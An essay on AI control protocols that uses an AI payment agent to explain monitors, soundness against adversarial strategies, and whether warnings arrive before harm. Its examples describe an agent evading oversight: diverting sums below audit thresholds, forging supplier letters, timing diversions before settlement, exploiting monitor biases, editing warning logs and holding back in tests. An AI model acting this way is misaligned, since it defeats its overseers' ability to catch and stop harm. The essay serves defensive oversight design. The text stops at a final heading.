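# AI control protocols and the timing of oversight: when a warning must arrive to stop a subverting model

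## Overseeing a model that may be working against its overseers

An AI control protocol is a procedure for using an AI model whose aims no one can be sure of. It specifies in advance which of the model's actions to check, who checks them, and what happens after a warning. An organization needs one when it wants to use a model but cannot rule out that the model would do something forbidden if it had the chance. Most of the methods are old. Auditors and computer-security departments have long used logs, spot checks, second signatures and the power to cancel to get honest results from people they could not fully trust, and these tools carry over to software fairly directly. The comparison is weaker on speed, because a dishonest clerk may need months to do serious damage, while a program can take hundreds of actions in an hour.

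### Agents and their actions

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, and developers usually produce it by training on data rather than writing it by hand. When the output is only text, a person decides what to do with it, but an AI agent can take actions itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines an agent as an AI that makes plans to reach goals, carries out multi-step tasks, and interacts with its environment with little or no human oversight. An agent might create files, do things on the web, or hand tasks to other agents.

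An action here is any output that changes something outside the model, such as a new file, an email or a payment order. The notes a model writes to itself while working out what to do are not actions, though an overseer may want to read them. A chatbot's user is already there to check its output, but an agent has no such check unless someone adds one. Casper and Mindermann say that people therefore have fewer chances to step in, which is one reason an agent's failures can do more harm than those of other AI systems.

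A firm might use an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent matches each bill against the record of what arrived, looks up the supplier's bank account and prepares a payment. It does this 200 times an hour, or once every 18 seconds. The payments collect in a batch, and the firm can recall any of them until the batch settles, after which they are all final.

Companies are already trying out something close to this. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, describe warehouse systems that detect a delivery, retrieve the bill and start the payment, though they consider adoption of such agents still early and limited. They divide a payment into three layers. At the top, the agent works out what to pay. Below it, fixed rules decide whether the payment may go ahead, and at the bottom the settlement system carries it out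 with legal finality. Only the top layer can produce different outputs from the same input on different runs. They worry most about an adaptive system that can make irreversible payments with no proper control in between.

The recall rule has real counterparts too. FMA's *Standard 8*, a rule from New Zealand's financial markets regulator, requires the operator of a settlement system to define when settlement is final and when a participant can no longer revoke an unsettled payment. Under such rules, a firm could lose the power to recall a payment before the money moves. The supplier payments, by contrast, can be recalled until they settle.

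### Mistakes and subversion

An agent that prepares 200 payments an hour will make some honest mistakes, such as paying a bill twice because the supplier sent it under two reference numbers. Suppose the agent instead replaces a supplier's account number with another one and files a forged letter announcing the supplier's new bank details, so that the paperwork looks in order. The firm may lose the same sum in both cases, but the second is subversion, which is a model's deliberate attempt to cause an outcome its overseers would prevent if they knew of it. The overseers are the people and trusted programs responsible for checking and stopping the model.

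Auditors draw much the same line. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 240* (2024), the Irish auditing standard on fraud, distinguishes fraud from error by whether the action behind a false figure was intentional and involved deception. For AI, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes misalignment, where a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, from mistakes, where the system did not know that its outputs would lead to harm. The paper uses "knowingly" so broadly that it covers biases a model picked up in training and harm the model makes no effort to hide. Subversion is narrower because it depends on the overseers not knowing what the model is doing.

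An overseer can use this distinction without settling whether a model has intentions in the full human sense, because what matters for oversight is where the bad actions fall. Suppose the firm checks every payment above $10,000 and none below, and a tenth of its payments are above that line. If double payments are equally common at all sizes, the firm finds about a tenth of them and can estimate how many it is missing. But an agent that is diverting money, and has noticed which payments are checked, will divert $9,000 at a time, and the firm will find nothing. Worse, the firm will have a spotless record that is worthless as evidence about the payments below $10,000, where the money is being diverted.

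This is why ordinary testing protects much better against mistakes than against subversion. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their paper because they expect standard safety engineering to cut that risk drastically, since no adversary is involved. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the rulebook that the audit office of the US Congress issues for federal agencies, explains that fraud is hard to detect because the person committing it also means to conceal it. An overseer guarding against subversion has to plan for the model's best available move, which its average behavior does little to predict. Oversight is therefore required to be sound, which means roughly that, if the stated assumptions hold, no strategy open to the model causes harm with more than a stated probability.

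### Alignment and control

Alignment and control are two broad ways to deal with a model that might do this. Alignment means giving the model the right aims, while control means limiting the harm if its aims are wrong. In the payment case, alignment researchers try to produce an agent with no inclination to divert money. Control researchers assume the agent may have that inclination and study how much it could still divert.

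Casper and Mindermann use "control" in its broad engineering sense, which covers monitoring any finished system and intervening where needed so that it behaves as desired. Shah and colleagues have a narrower sense in mind when they describe two lines of defense. Developers first try to train an aligned model. In case that fails, they surround the model with security measures meant to prevent severe harm anyway. For this second line, Shah and colleagues compare the model to what computer security calls an untrusted insider, someone who has a legitimate account and real work to do but may also have bad motives. In *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) asked how to get useful work from a capable untrusted model while assuming that it may try to subvert the checks.

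Testing may not show whether the first line held. Casper and Mindermann report that models can now often tell when someone is testing them, which makes the results less trustworthy. If a firm runs its payment agent on a thousand dummy invoices, the agent may recognize them as dummies and treat them differently from real ones. With control, the overseer can remain unsure of the model's goals and still prevent a bad payment from going out.

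The drawback is that the checks now have to work against a capable opponent. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as a system's abilities increasingly exceed its overseer's, so they want AI to help oversee it. But then someone has to ask whether the AI overseers have the right aims, and Casper and Mindermann call this a core gap in the research. Control therefore seems to complement alignment but is doubtful as a replacement for it, at least for models much more capable than the people and programs watching them.

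### The parts of a control protocol

Every protocol needs a way to notice trouble and a way to act on it. A monitor is a person or program that examines actions and can raise a signal, which is a warning that an action or a pattern of actions may be harmful. If the action was harmless, the signal is a false alarm. An intervention is whatever the overseer does to prevent the harm. The protocol specifies how to respond to each signal before the agent starts work. GAO similarly asks managers to establish controls through written policies and procedures. If a clerk has to decide on the spot whether a warning justifies shutting down the payment run, it is hard to predict how well the clerk will decide.

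The simplest part is reviewing logs, which are records of what happened in a computer system. At the firm, the payment system logs the time, amount, recipient and account number of every payment, and a monitoring program reads the log and raises a signal whenever a known supplier's account number differs from last time. The payment system has to write this log itself, because an agent that could edit the log could hide what it had done. Accountants call this principle segregation of duties. GAO wants different people to authorize, process and review a transaction so that no one person controls every important step, and warns that even this fails if two of them collude.

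Auditing a sample checks fewer payments more thoroughly. Every hour a clerk picks 10 of the 200 payments at random and telephones the suppliers to confirm their bank details. If the agent has diverted one payment that hour, the clerk has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it. That chance is low, but if the agent cannot predict which payments the clerk will pick, it cannot reduce the chance further by choosing its amounts carefully, as it could with the $10,000 rule.

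To hold an action is to keep it from taking effect until someone has checked it. The firm could hold each payment to a new account number until a second clerk approves it. Davidovic and Tourpe favor this kind of human approval for high-risk and high-value payments, but note that the delay can cause problems, such as leaving a company short of cash at the wrong moment. If a proper check takes three minutes, checking all 200 payments each hour would occupy ten clerks full time. Most firms would presumably hold a few payments and let the rest through.

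A blunter response is for the overseer to stop the agent by cutting off its access to the payment system, perhaps after several signals in quick succession. Davidovic and Tourpe want payment systems to have such "kill switches" because errors may be impossible to reverse after settlement. They prefer graduated responses to an abrupt shutdown, since a badly designed switch can become a single point of failure or give an attacker an easy way to halt everyone's payments. Stopping the agent prevents further bad payments but doesn't remove those already in the batch.

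To undo a payment, the firm must recall it before the batch settles. After that, it can still ask for the money back or go to court. GAO's list of standard controls includes recovery audits, which are used to find overpayments and try to reclaim them. But recovery depends on who has the money. A supplier paid twice by accident will probably return the extra payment, while the recipient of a diverted payment probably won't and may be impossible to find.

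GAO first divides controls by timing. A preventive control is meant to avoid an unwanted event before it occurs, and a detective control discovers one afterwards so that someone can correct it. Agencies can often use the same check either way, depending on when they run it. The value of a detective control depends on how quickly the correction follows. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first, which is sensible, but with 200 payments an hour and a limited number of clerks, oversight will still depend heavily on warnings about payments that the agent has already prepared.

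Suppose two firms run the same payment agent and the same monitor with the same settings, so both monitors find the same share of diverted payments and raise the same number of false alarms. Both firms' payment batches settle at 4:00 p.m. At 3:10, the agent at each firm diverts a payment, and the monitor flags it within a minute. At the first firm, a clerk reads warnings as they come in. She gets to this one at 3:20, checks the account number and recalls the payment by 3:30. At the second firm, warnings go into a daily report, which a manager opens at 5:00. He gets the same information as the clerk, but the payment has already settled and he can't recall it.

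The two monitors would score the same if tested on their own, but only the first firm is protected. How early must a warning arrive, and what must happen after it, for a monitor to prevent a harm rather than only record it?

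## What it means for a protocol to be sound

The clerk who recalled the diverted payment by 3:30 stopped one diversion. The firm can't tell from her success whether she would have stopped another that the agent could have tried just as easily. An overseer worried about subversion needs an answer that covers everything the agent might try.

### The definition

Call the protocol *P*. Let *S* be the class of strategies that the model might use against it, where a strategy is a complete plan for what to do in every situation, including after the model has seen which of its payments someone checked. The overseer also has to say what counts as harm, over what period, and how large a chance of it is tolerable. Call that chance ε. Then *P* is sound against *S*, with bound ε, if

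Pr(harm when the model uses *s* against *P*) ≤ ε, for every strategy *s* in *S*.

The overseer fixes *P* first, and the model then chooses *s*. The probability covers chance events, such as which payments a clerk draws or whether she misreads an account number. The bound must hold for each strategy separately, so the probability does not depend on how likely the model is to choose any of them.

The hourly audit of 10 random payments shows how much a protocol's guarantee depends on the response to a bad payment and on what counts as harm. Suppose the clerk makes her calls at the end of the hour and recalls only the diverted payments she finds. If harm means that even one diverted payment settles, the audit guarantees nothing, because she can find at most 10 and an agent that diverts 11 is certain to succeed. If she instead recalls everything from that hour after finding a single bad payment,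 the agent's best strategy is to divert one payment, which gets through 95% of the time. That is still a poor bound. But if the firm can accept small losses and counts it as harm only when ten or more diverted payments settle in an hour, the agent's best strategy works about 59% of the time, and the clerk could reduce that to below 5% by making 51 calls instead of 10.

The definition of soundness comes from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted program, the prover, tries to convince a simpler program, the verifier, that an answer is correct. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) defines a verifier as sound if, for every prover, question and wrong answer, it accepts the answer with at most a stated probability. The guarantee holds even if the prover has the verifier's specification and unlimited computing power. The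 payment case differs in a way that matters for timing, because a diverted payment will settle unless somebody stops it, whereas a wrong answer in an interactive proof does no damage until the verifier accepts it.

### Why the protocol comes first

The firm has to write its procedure without knowing the agent's plan, so it needs one protocol that works against every plan the agent might have. Soundness would be trivial if the firm could choose a protocol after learning the plan, because for any given plan, some protocol defeats it. For example, if the firm knew that the agent would divert the 47th payment of the hour, a clerk could check that payment.

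Cryptographers have reasoned this way since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs set out his rules for military ciphers. The best known, as translated in Knowino's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, is that the method must not need to be kept secret and should cause no problems if the enemy gets hold of it. Claude Shannon's version was "The enemy knows the system." Kerckhoffs meant that the designer should assume the enemy already has the method and rely only on the secrecy of the key, though armies didn't have to publish their ciphers. It is sensible to assume the same of an AI agent, which might find the firm's accounting manual in a shared folder or notice that nobody ever asks about payments below $10,000.

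In the audit, the random draw serves the same purpose as the key. Because of it, the clerk has a 1 in 20 chance of finding a single diverted payment, even if the agent knows the rule. No other way of choosing ten payments can guarantee a better chance, because the agent could also pick its payment at random, and then any ten payments the clerk checked would include it 1 time in 20.

This is a small case of John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which applies to games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, explains that in such games a player who commits first to a randomized plan can guarantee herself the same average payoff she would get by replying to her opponent's best randomized plan. She therefore loses nothing by announcing the odds. Conitzer adds that committing to the odds is different from letting the opponent see the result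 of the draw before replying. The firm can safely tell the agent that it checks 10 payments in 200, but it must not let the agent see this hour's list of payments to check.

If the agent hasn't studied the firm's checks, the firm may have prepared for a better informed opponent than it faces. According to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014), this need not put the firm at a disadvantage. In security problems that meet a certain restriction on how the defender can assign guards, the defender's best plan against an attacker who has watched it is also an equilibrium plan when both sides move at once. In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own plan.

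Committing first can even be an advantage. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) studied an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to inspect and faces someone who can see when each inspection happens. Suppose two batches settle in an afternoon, the firm can audit only one, and the penalty for getting caught equals the gain from a successful diversion. By von Stengel's formula, the firm should audit the first batch with probability one third and otherwise save the audit for the second. An agent that diverts money in the first batch succeeds two times in three and is caught the third time, for an average gain of a third of a diversion. An agent that waits can succeed only if the audit has already been used, which happens a third of the time, so its average gain is the same.

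When the inspector can publicly commit to such a schedule, von Stengel finds that the other side acts legally for as long as inspections remain. This is encouraging for arms control, but it relies on deterrence, and a subverting model may not mind getting caught. If the penalty is zero, the firm should toss a coin under the same formula, and the agent gets a diversion through half the time. A claim of soundness has to cover that agent as well, unless the overseer has good reason to leave it out of *S*.

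### Soundness and average reliability

Suppose the firm makes 100 types of payment, all equally common, and its monitor catches every error in 99 of them and none in the last. Honest mistakes fall evenly across the types, so the monitor catches 99% of them. An agent that knows which type the monitor misses will put every diversion there, and the same monitor will catch 0%. The 99% was an average over a particular spread of errors, and a subverting model can choose a different spread. An agent that has only narrowed the gap down to four types and guesses among them still has a 25% chance of success.

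A second monitor might catch 90% of errors of every type, with its misses falling at random. It would score lower than the first monitor in an ordinary test, 90% against 99%, but any single diversion would still fail nine times out of ten, even if the agent knew everything about the monitor. A firm buying on average scores would therefore choose the wrong monitor.

Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, distinguishes reliable software, which withstands random faults, from secure software, which must also withstand an intelligent opponent who makes things fail "in the worst possible way at the worst possible time". He calls writing the first kind programming Murphy's computer and, borrowing Anderson and Needham's phrase, writing the second "programming Satan's computer". Amit and Goldwasser's paper makes a similar distinction for AI. A model's accuracy on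 a benchmark is an average over many questions, so a user can't be certain from it that any particular answer is correct.

The problem is worse when the monitor is an AI model, because such monitors tend to have systematic preferences. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that developers judge these monitors by average performance, which can hide consistent failures. They cite evidence that language models acting as judges agree well with people overall, yet favor some answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them. An agent that learned of a similar bias in the firm's monitor could write its payment notes to exploit it.

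Better testing helps somewhat. In a test with a thousand random errors, about ten would be of the type the monitor can't detect, and a tester who broke down the results by type would spot at once that it missed all ten. The gap is much harder to find when it doesn't match any category on the tester's list, for example if the monitor misses errors in payments whose reference number ends in a letter.

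### Soundness and usefulness

The firm could make its protocol perfectly sound by blocking every payment. No diverted payment would settle, whatever the agent tried, but no supplier would get paid either. Lamport's *Liveness* gives an example of this problem from computer science. If two programs must never enter a certain stretch of code at the same time, an algorithm trivially meets that requirement if no program ever enters.

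A protocol therefore needs a second number besides ε to measure how much harmless work it lets through. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. A soundness error occurs when the verifier accepts a false claim, even if the prover chose its strategy to cause this. A completeness error occurs when the verifier rejects an honest proof of a true claim. For the firm, a soundness error is a diverted payment that settles, and a completeness error is a good payment that doesn't.

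Adding checks usually makes a protocol less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one. Zhang and colleagues analyze a person who tests a model's claim through a series of small checks and rejects it as soon as one fails. Suppose every payment goes through five such checks, each of which passes a diverted payment at most half the time and a harmless one 99% of the time. A diverted payment then gets through at most 1 time in 32. A harmless payment passes all five about 95% of the time, so the firm wrongly blocks about ten payments an hour. With ten checks, a diverted payment gets through at most about 1 time in 1,000, and the firm wrongly blocks about 19 payments an hour.

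That calculation makes the strong assumption that the agent's chance of passing each check is at most half, whatever happened in the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues require the same of their checks. If all five checks rely on the same forged letter from the supplier, an agent that passes the first will probably pass the rest, and the true bound is closer to 1 in 2 than 1 in 32.

### An argument in five premises

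No one can try out every strategy in *S*, so the case for soundness has to be an argument that covers them all at once. For a protocol that relies on signals, the argument has five premises:

1. Every harmful course of action passes a monitored point.
2. The evidence at that point distinguishes it from harmless work, so that the monitor raises a signal.
3. The signal arrives in time to prevent the harm.
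4. The overseer can intervene, and does.
5. The model cannot alter or silence the signal.

If a strategy in *S* would otherwise end with a diverted payment settling, the diversion passes a monitored point (premise 1), and the monitor there raises a signal (premise 2). The signal reaches the overseer intact (premise 5) while there is still time to act on it (premise 3), and the overseer recalls the payment (premise 4). This reasoning doesn't depend on which strategy is used, so it holds for all of *S*.

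In practice, each premise will hold only with some probability. Suppose each of the five has at most a 1% chance of failing, whatever the model does. Harm requires at least one failure, so its probability is at most the sum of these chances, or 5%. This limit holds even if the failures are connected, which matters because a capable model may be able to cause several at once. The firm needs all five premises to hold, so each possible failure adds to the risk. Multiplying the chances would give a much smaller number, but that calculation is for independent layers of defense, any one of which is enough to stop the harm.

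The argument fails if any one of its five premises is missing. Suppose the firm monitors every outgoing payment, but no one monitors the refunds that the agent can issue to customers. The agent can then send itself a refund, however well the firm monitors payments.

Or suppose every route is monitored, but the agent has invented a supplier, a delivery and a bill that all agree with one another. The payment passes the monitor and looks exactly like the other 199. In this case the monitor lacks the evidence it needs, but a monitor can also fail to understand evidence it has. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one language model challenges another's answers and accepts or rejects them. Near the limit of its competence, the checking model may miss flawed arguments and reject good ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, its verdicts were not much better than chance.

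The firm with the daily report met every condition except timing. A warning can also arrive early and still achieve nothing. The clerk may see it at 3:20, but only the treasurer can authorize a recall of the payment, and the treasurer is on a plane. Or the clerk may dismiss it after dealing with forty false alarms that day. If the agent can edit the list of open warnings, it can also mark the ones about itself as resolved before anyone reads them.

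A firm that lacks any of the five premises loses its reason for believing that no strategy by the agent would work. The firm still might not lose money, because the agent might be honest or might not notice the gap.

Sometimes an overseer can change the procedure so that it depends less on a premise. If the firm holds every payment until a clerk approves it, a late or missing signal only delays the payment. Zhang and colleagues use a similar default in their reviews, rejecting any claim that has not earned acceptance by the end of the allotted rounds. Such a default requires enough staff to check everything, and the agent can now gain by forging an approval.

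A designer may also be able to remove an assumption altogether. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses a computer that stores its users' passwords in a file. An ordinarily careful engineer adds more and more protection around the file. An engineer with what the dialogue calls security mindset dislikes having to assume that no one can read it, and looks for a way to check passwords without storing them anywhere. The firm, which now has to catch every account number the agent changes, could do something similar. If the agent could only name a supplier, and the payment system looked up the account number in a register the agent can't edit, there would be no changed numbers to catch. The invented supplier would still be a problem, but a smaller one.

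### Does worst-case reasoning ask too much?

Many algorithms researchers think worst-case guarantees are overrated. Tim Roughgarden, in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020), argues that they make algorithms look far worse than they are and sometimes rank the better algorithm below the worse one. Worst-case analysis assumes, in effect, that an adversary chose the input after seeing the algorithm. He prefers to specify the relevant inputs and prove guarantees for those.

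Judging an algorithm by its average case seems right for sorting a list or planning a delivery route, because no one is arranging the data to cause trouble, but a subverting model may be choosing its actions to do so. In the post *Worst Case Thinking in AI Alignment*, Buck Shlegeris separates this reason for pessimism from others often confused with it. If half the models that a training process could produce are safe, there is a 50% chance of getting a safe one, since the training process isn't trying to pick a bad one. But if an unaligned model is choosing its actions to get past ten smart reviewers, it isn't reassuring that only a few of its possible actions would be disastrous, because the model will look for those few.

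A more serious worry is that no protocol would pass. One commenter on the post expects most worst-case assumptions to make the problem impossible. Cormac Herley, in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, adds that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. So no one can refute the claim that some precaution is necessary, and the list of demands can only grow. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) compares security tools to fishing nets and argues that some fish will slip through any net. It recommends repeatedly looking for a way through the current defenses and patching it.

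Soundness as defined above is a much weaker requirement than absolute security, to which these are good objections. It applies the worst case only to the stated harm, so the firm can still judge speed and convenience by averages. It also allows a probability ε above zero. And it is relative to *S*, so an overseer who can't defend against every conceivable strategy can claim soundness against fewer of them, provided there is a good argument for leaving the rest out.

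Cryptographers routinely specify which provers a soundness claim covers. *VRMaaS* (2026) explains the usual distinction between a "proof", which is sound against any prover, and an "argument", which is sound only against provers with realistic computing power. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), on checking that a company ran the AI model it promised, defines both full soundness and a weaker "other-model" soundness, which is relative to a particular distribution of models.

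Narrowing can also go badly wrong. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto from researchers who build tools that search programs for errors, reports that they know of no realistic tool for analyzing whole programs that doesn't deliberately ignore some features of the programming language. Handling every feature properly would make the results too vague to use. The researchers accept this, but ask their colleagues to state what their tools leave out and measure how much it matters. For example, a tool might be sound except for "eval", a JavaScript command that runs a piece of text as code. Nearly every large JavaScript program uses eval, so this is not a minor exception.

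An overseer has to be stricter than these researchers. Programmers don't normally use "eval" to fool an error-finding tool, so measuring how often it appears gives a fair idea of the damage. A subverting model, however, would choose whatever strategy the overseer had left out. The firm should therefore exclude a strategy only if it has reason to think the agent is unable to use it, not because the strategy is rare or hasn't been seen yet. For example, the firm can check that the agent has no access to the second clerk's signing key and so can't forge her approval. But if the agent has never split a diversion into small amounts, that doesn't show that it can't. Claims about ability fall somewhere in between. The firm might exclude strategies that need two copies of the agent to coordinate without exchanging messages, because tests suggest they can't. But the agent may have held back in the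 tests, and the next version may do better, so the firm would have to justify the exclusion again with every upgrade.

A clearly stated *S* also partly answers Herley. A single strategy in *S* that causes harm more often than ε refutes the claim of soundness. And if the agent really has no way to issue refunds, the firm can drop its check on refunds, so the demands can shrink as well as grow.

It is safer for the firm to define *S* as everything the agent's access allows, minus a few named exclusions, each justified by an argument. *S* then includes attacks that no one foresaw, so the five premises must cover them too. If the firm lists only the attacks its staff have thought of, a clever agent could think of another that falls outside *S*.

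## Why detection, decision and response must fit before the harm

The clerk finished recalling the diverted payment at 3:30, 20 minutes after the diversion and 30 minutes before the batch settled. The monitor took one of those 20 minutes to send its signal, and the clerk took the other 19. A signal arrives in time only if delays like these add up to less than the time between the subversion and the harm, and the hard part is estimating them accurately.

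### The timing condition

Start the clock when the agent takes the harmful action. The monitor has to raise a signal, someone has to decide what to do about it, and that person or program then has to do it. All of this must happen by the deadline, the last moment at which an intervention can still prevent the harm:

time to signal + time to decide + time to act ≤ time to deadline.

The response time is the time it takes to decide and act. The timing condition is that the signal must arrive at least that long before the deadline. The clerk's response time was 19 minutes, so she could have used any signal that arrived by 3:41.

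A faster monitor wouldn't help the manager who reads his warnings after the batch has settled. A minute saved on detection, decision or response is equally useful, but a firm can't save more time on a step than that step takes. The clerk's monitor takes one minute out of 20, so even an instant one would save her only that minute.

The agent can also leave the clerk too little time by choosing when to divert a payment. If it diverts one at 3:55, the signal comes at 3:56, but the clerk isn't ready to recall the payment until 4:15, after it has become final. So although the clerk's firm stopped the diversion at 3:10, its oversight is not sound against an agent that knows when the batch settles. The firm could fix this by closing the batch to new payments at 3:40 and putting later ones into the next batch. That would leave at least 20 minutes to detect and recall any diverted payment, provided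 that the bank accepts recalls right up to settlement.

### Time-based security

Winn Schwartau, a writer on information security, derives the same inequality from burglary. In what he calls time-based security, *P* is how long the protection holds an attacker up, *D* is how long detection takes, and *R* is how long the reaction takes, including any decision. The defense works if

P > D + R.

Bank vaults already have a rated *P*, the time a torch of a given temperature needs to burn through the wall. A jeweler's window has a *P* of about zero, because one hammer blow breaks it. If the alarm takes one second to go off and the police take two minutes to arrive, robbers have 121 seconds inside, and the owner has to ask how much they can carry off in that time. Schwartau calls this period the exposure, *E* = *D* + *R*.

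He recommends setting *P* to zero for computer networks too, since no one knows how long a firewall will hold. In his example, a system detects an attack in 10 seconds. Notifying someone takes another two minutes, that person needs five minutes to get to where they can act, and the fix takes two more. The exposure is 9 minutes and 10 seconds, and detection accounts for only 10 seconds of it. He says notification alone can take as long as 64 hours, which is the time from 5:00 p.m. on a Friday to 9:00 a.m. on a Monday.

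Schwartau leaves insiders out of this example, and an AI agent with access to the payment system is an insider. No barrier delays the agent, because preparing payments is its job. The firm's *P* comes entirely from the wait before settlement. If payments settled instantly, the agent could complete about 30 during an exposure of 9 minutes and 10 seconds.

Exposure is still a useful number when the firm can tolerate a small loss. If the firm considers it harm only when ten or more diverted payments settle, it can allow some exposure even with instant settlement. The agent prepares its tenth payment 162 seconds after its first, so the firm has to detect the first diversion and cut off the agent's access within that time.

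### The critical detection point

Schwartau's inequality has a single detection time, but most attacks take several steps, and the defender may notice any of them. Engineers who protect nuclear sites have worked out how to combine these chances. Rodriguez and Snell (2007), in *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model*, course notes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, follow an intruder who wants to destroy a pump:

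| Step | Time it takes | Chance of detection | Time left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get through the fence | 6 s | 0.1 | 308 s |
| Get through the outer door | 84 s | 0.6 | 224 s |
| Get through the wall | 120 s | 0.7 | 104 s |
| Get through the inner door | 84 s | 0.9 | 20 s |
| Destroy the pump | 20 s | 1.0 | 0 s |

Detection comes at the end of each step. It is certain at the last step because the loss of the pump reveals the attack.

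The guards need 120 seconds. We can find which sensors would warn them in time by starting at the pump and working outwards, adding up the delays until the total exceeds 120 seconds. Getting through the inner door and destroying the pump take 104 seconds together, which is too short, but adding the wall brings the total to 224 seconds. The outer door is therefore the critical detection point, the last place on the intruder's path where detection still leaves the guards enough time.

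The intruder reaches that point unnoticed with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the guards can interrupt the attack with probability 0.64. The sensors have an almost 99% chance of detecting the intruder before the pump is destroyed, but most of the later detections come too late. If the guards needed only 100 seconds, the critical detection point would move inwards to the wall, and the probability of interruption would rise to 0.89 with the same sensors.

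Rodriguez and Snell consider two simpler measures and find both inadequate. The first compares the total delay along the intruder's path with the response time, but delay is of little use until someone knows the intruder is there. The second is the overall chance of detection, and they object that "Detection without sufficient subsequent delay is not meaningful." They count delay only from when someone has assessed the alarm and notified the guards, not from when the sensor goes off.

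An intruder who knows where the critical detection point is will try to stay unnoticed before it and move quickly after it. In one of the course exercises, an intruder can open vehicle doors with power tools in 120 seconds, with a 0.8 chance of detection, or blow them open in 30 seconds, with a 0.99 chance. Once the guards can no longer arrive in time, explosives are the better choice. Likewise, an agent that knows the clerk needs 19 minutes has no reason to disguise what it does in the last 15 minutes.

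### The EASI formula

The pump calculation treats every time as exact. Sandia had a way of dealing with uncertain times by the 1970s, called EASI, for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, presented it as a method simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator. Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, set out the mathematics. For a path with three sensors, the formula is

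P(I) = P(A₁) P(R|A₁)
+ [1 − P(A₁)] P(A₂) P(R|A₂)
+ [1 − P(A₁)] [1 − P(A₂)] P(A₃) P(R|A₃),

and every further sensor adds another term of the same kind.

P(I) is the probability of interruption. P(Aᵢ), the probability that sensor *i* leads to an alarm that reaches the guards, is the chance that the sensor detects the intruder, P(Dᵢ), times the chance that the message gets through, P(C). P(R|Aᵢ) is the probability that guards alerted by that alarm arrive before the intruder finishes. The factors in square brackets are the chances that the earlier sensors raised no alarm. Each term therefore covers the case where sensor *i* raises the first alarm, which gives the guards the most time.

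Uncertain delays come in through P(R|A). Let *t*ₐ be the time the intruder still needs when the sensor goes off, and *t*ᵣ the guards' response time. The guards succeed if *t*ₐ − *t*ᵣ > 0. Bennett and Sasser assume that both times vary independently and follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curve. The margin between them then also follows a bell curve, with

μ = E(tₐ) − E(tᵣ) and σ² = var(tₐ) + var(tᵣ),

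where E is the average of a time and var its variance, a measure of spread. The average and variance of *t*ₐ are the sums of those for the intruder's remaining steps. P(R|A) is the chance that the margin is above zero, and they approximate it by

P(R|A) ≈ exp(1.7μ/σ) / [1 + exp(1.7μ/σ)].

If the guards need the same average time as the intruder, they have a 50% chance of arriving in time. That chance rises to about 85% with a margin of one standard deviation (σ) and 97% with a margin of two.

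In one of Bennett and Sasser's examples, a camera detects an intruder with probability 0.3, and sensors on two doors each detect him with probability 0.97. Each alarm reaches the guards 90% of the time. The intruder has 7.6 minutes left at the camera, 3.6 at the first door and 0.1 at the second, and the guards take 4 minutes on average to respond. At least one alarm reaches them 98.8% of the time, but the probability that they interrupt the intruder is only 0.35. Most of that probability comes from the camera. The rest comes from the first door, where the guards are 0.4 minutes too slow on average but still arrive soon enough in about one case in eight.

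The site can raise the probability of interruption in several ways. If the guards need only 2 minutes to respond, it rises to 0.91. *Users Guide for EASI Graphics* (Sasser, 1978) uses the same example and finds that a 3-minute response already gives about 0.88. A much better camera, with a detection probability of 0.8, gives only 0.75. Slowing the intruder in the hallway between the two doors works better than a better camera, for instance with a barrier that the first door's alarm sets off. If crossing the hallway takes 2 to 2.5 minutes instead of half a minute, the probability of interruption approaches 0.9. The payment system could do much the same by automatically holding any payment that the monitor flags.

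Relying on averages is risky when the margin is thin. In *Path Analysis* (2011), a later Sandia exercise, the intruder has 164 seconds left at the critical detection point and the guards take 146 seconds on average to respond. If both times were exact, the probability of interruption would be about 0.78. But the guards' response time has a standard deviation of 44 seconds, and the exercise puts the probability at 0.54. Cutting the average response to 90 seconds raises it to 0.88, and adding two minutes of delay at the target raises it to 0.99. The exercise then adds a sensor on the fence, and the probability stays at 0.99.

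Some of EASI's assumptions are doubtful. JAEA (2014), Japan's atomic energy agency, points out that EASI treats the detection and communication probabilities as exactly known. JAEA replaces them with ranges, so P(I) is also a range. The formula also assumes that each alarm has an independent chance of getting through. But if the line to the guards is dead, every alarm fails, so P(I) can't be higher than P(C), however many sensors there are. The P(I) of 0.91 in Bennett and Sasser's example is above their 90% chance of communication, so it depends on a second message getting through where the first did not.

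The bell curve also overstates the defender's chance of responding in time when the adversary can choose when to act. If the clerk usually takes 10 minutes but is slower over lunch, the agent can divert its payments then. Rodriguez and Snell recommend entering a response time that the guards can reliably meet, which should normally be longer than the average. To claim soundness, the firm should use a response time that the clerk can meet even at the slowest time of day.

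### A wrong payment in three steps

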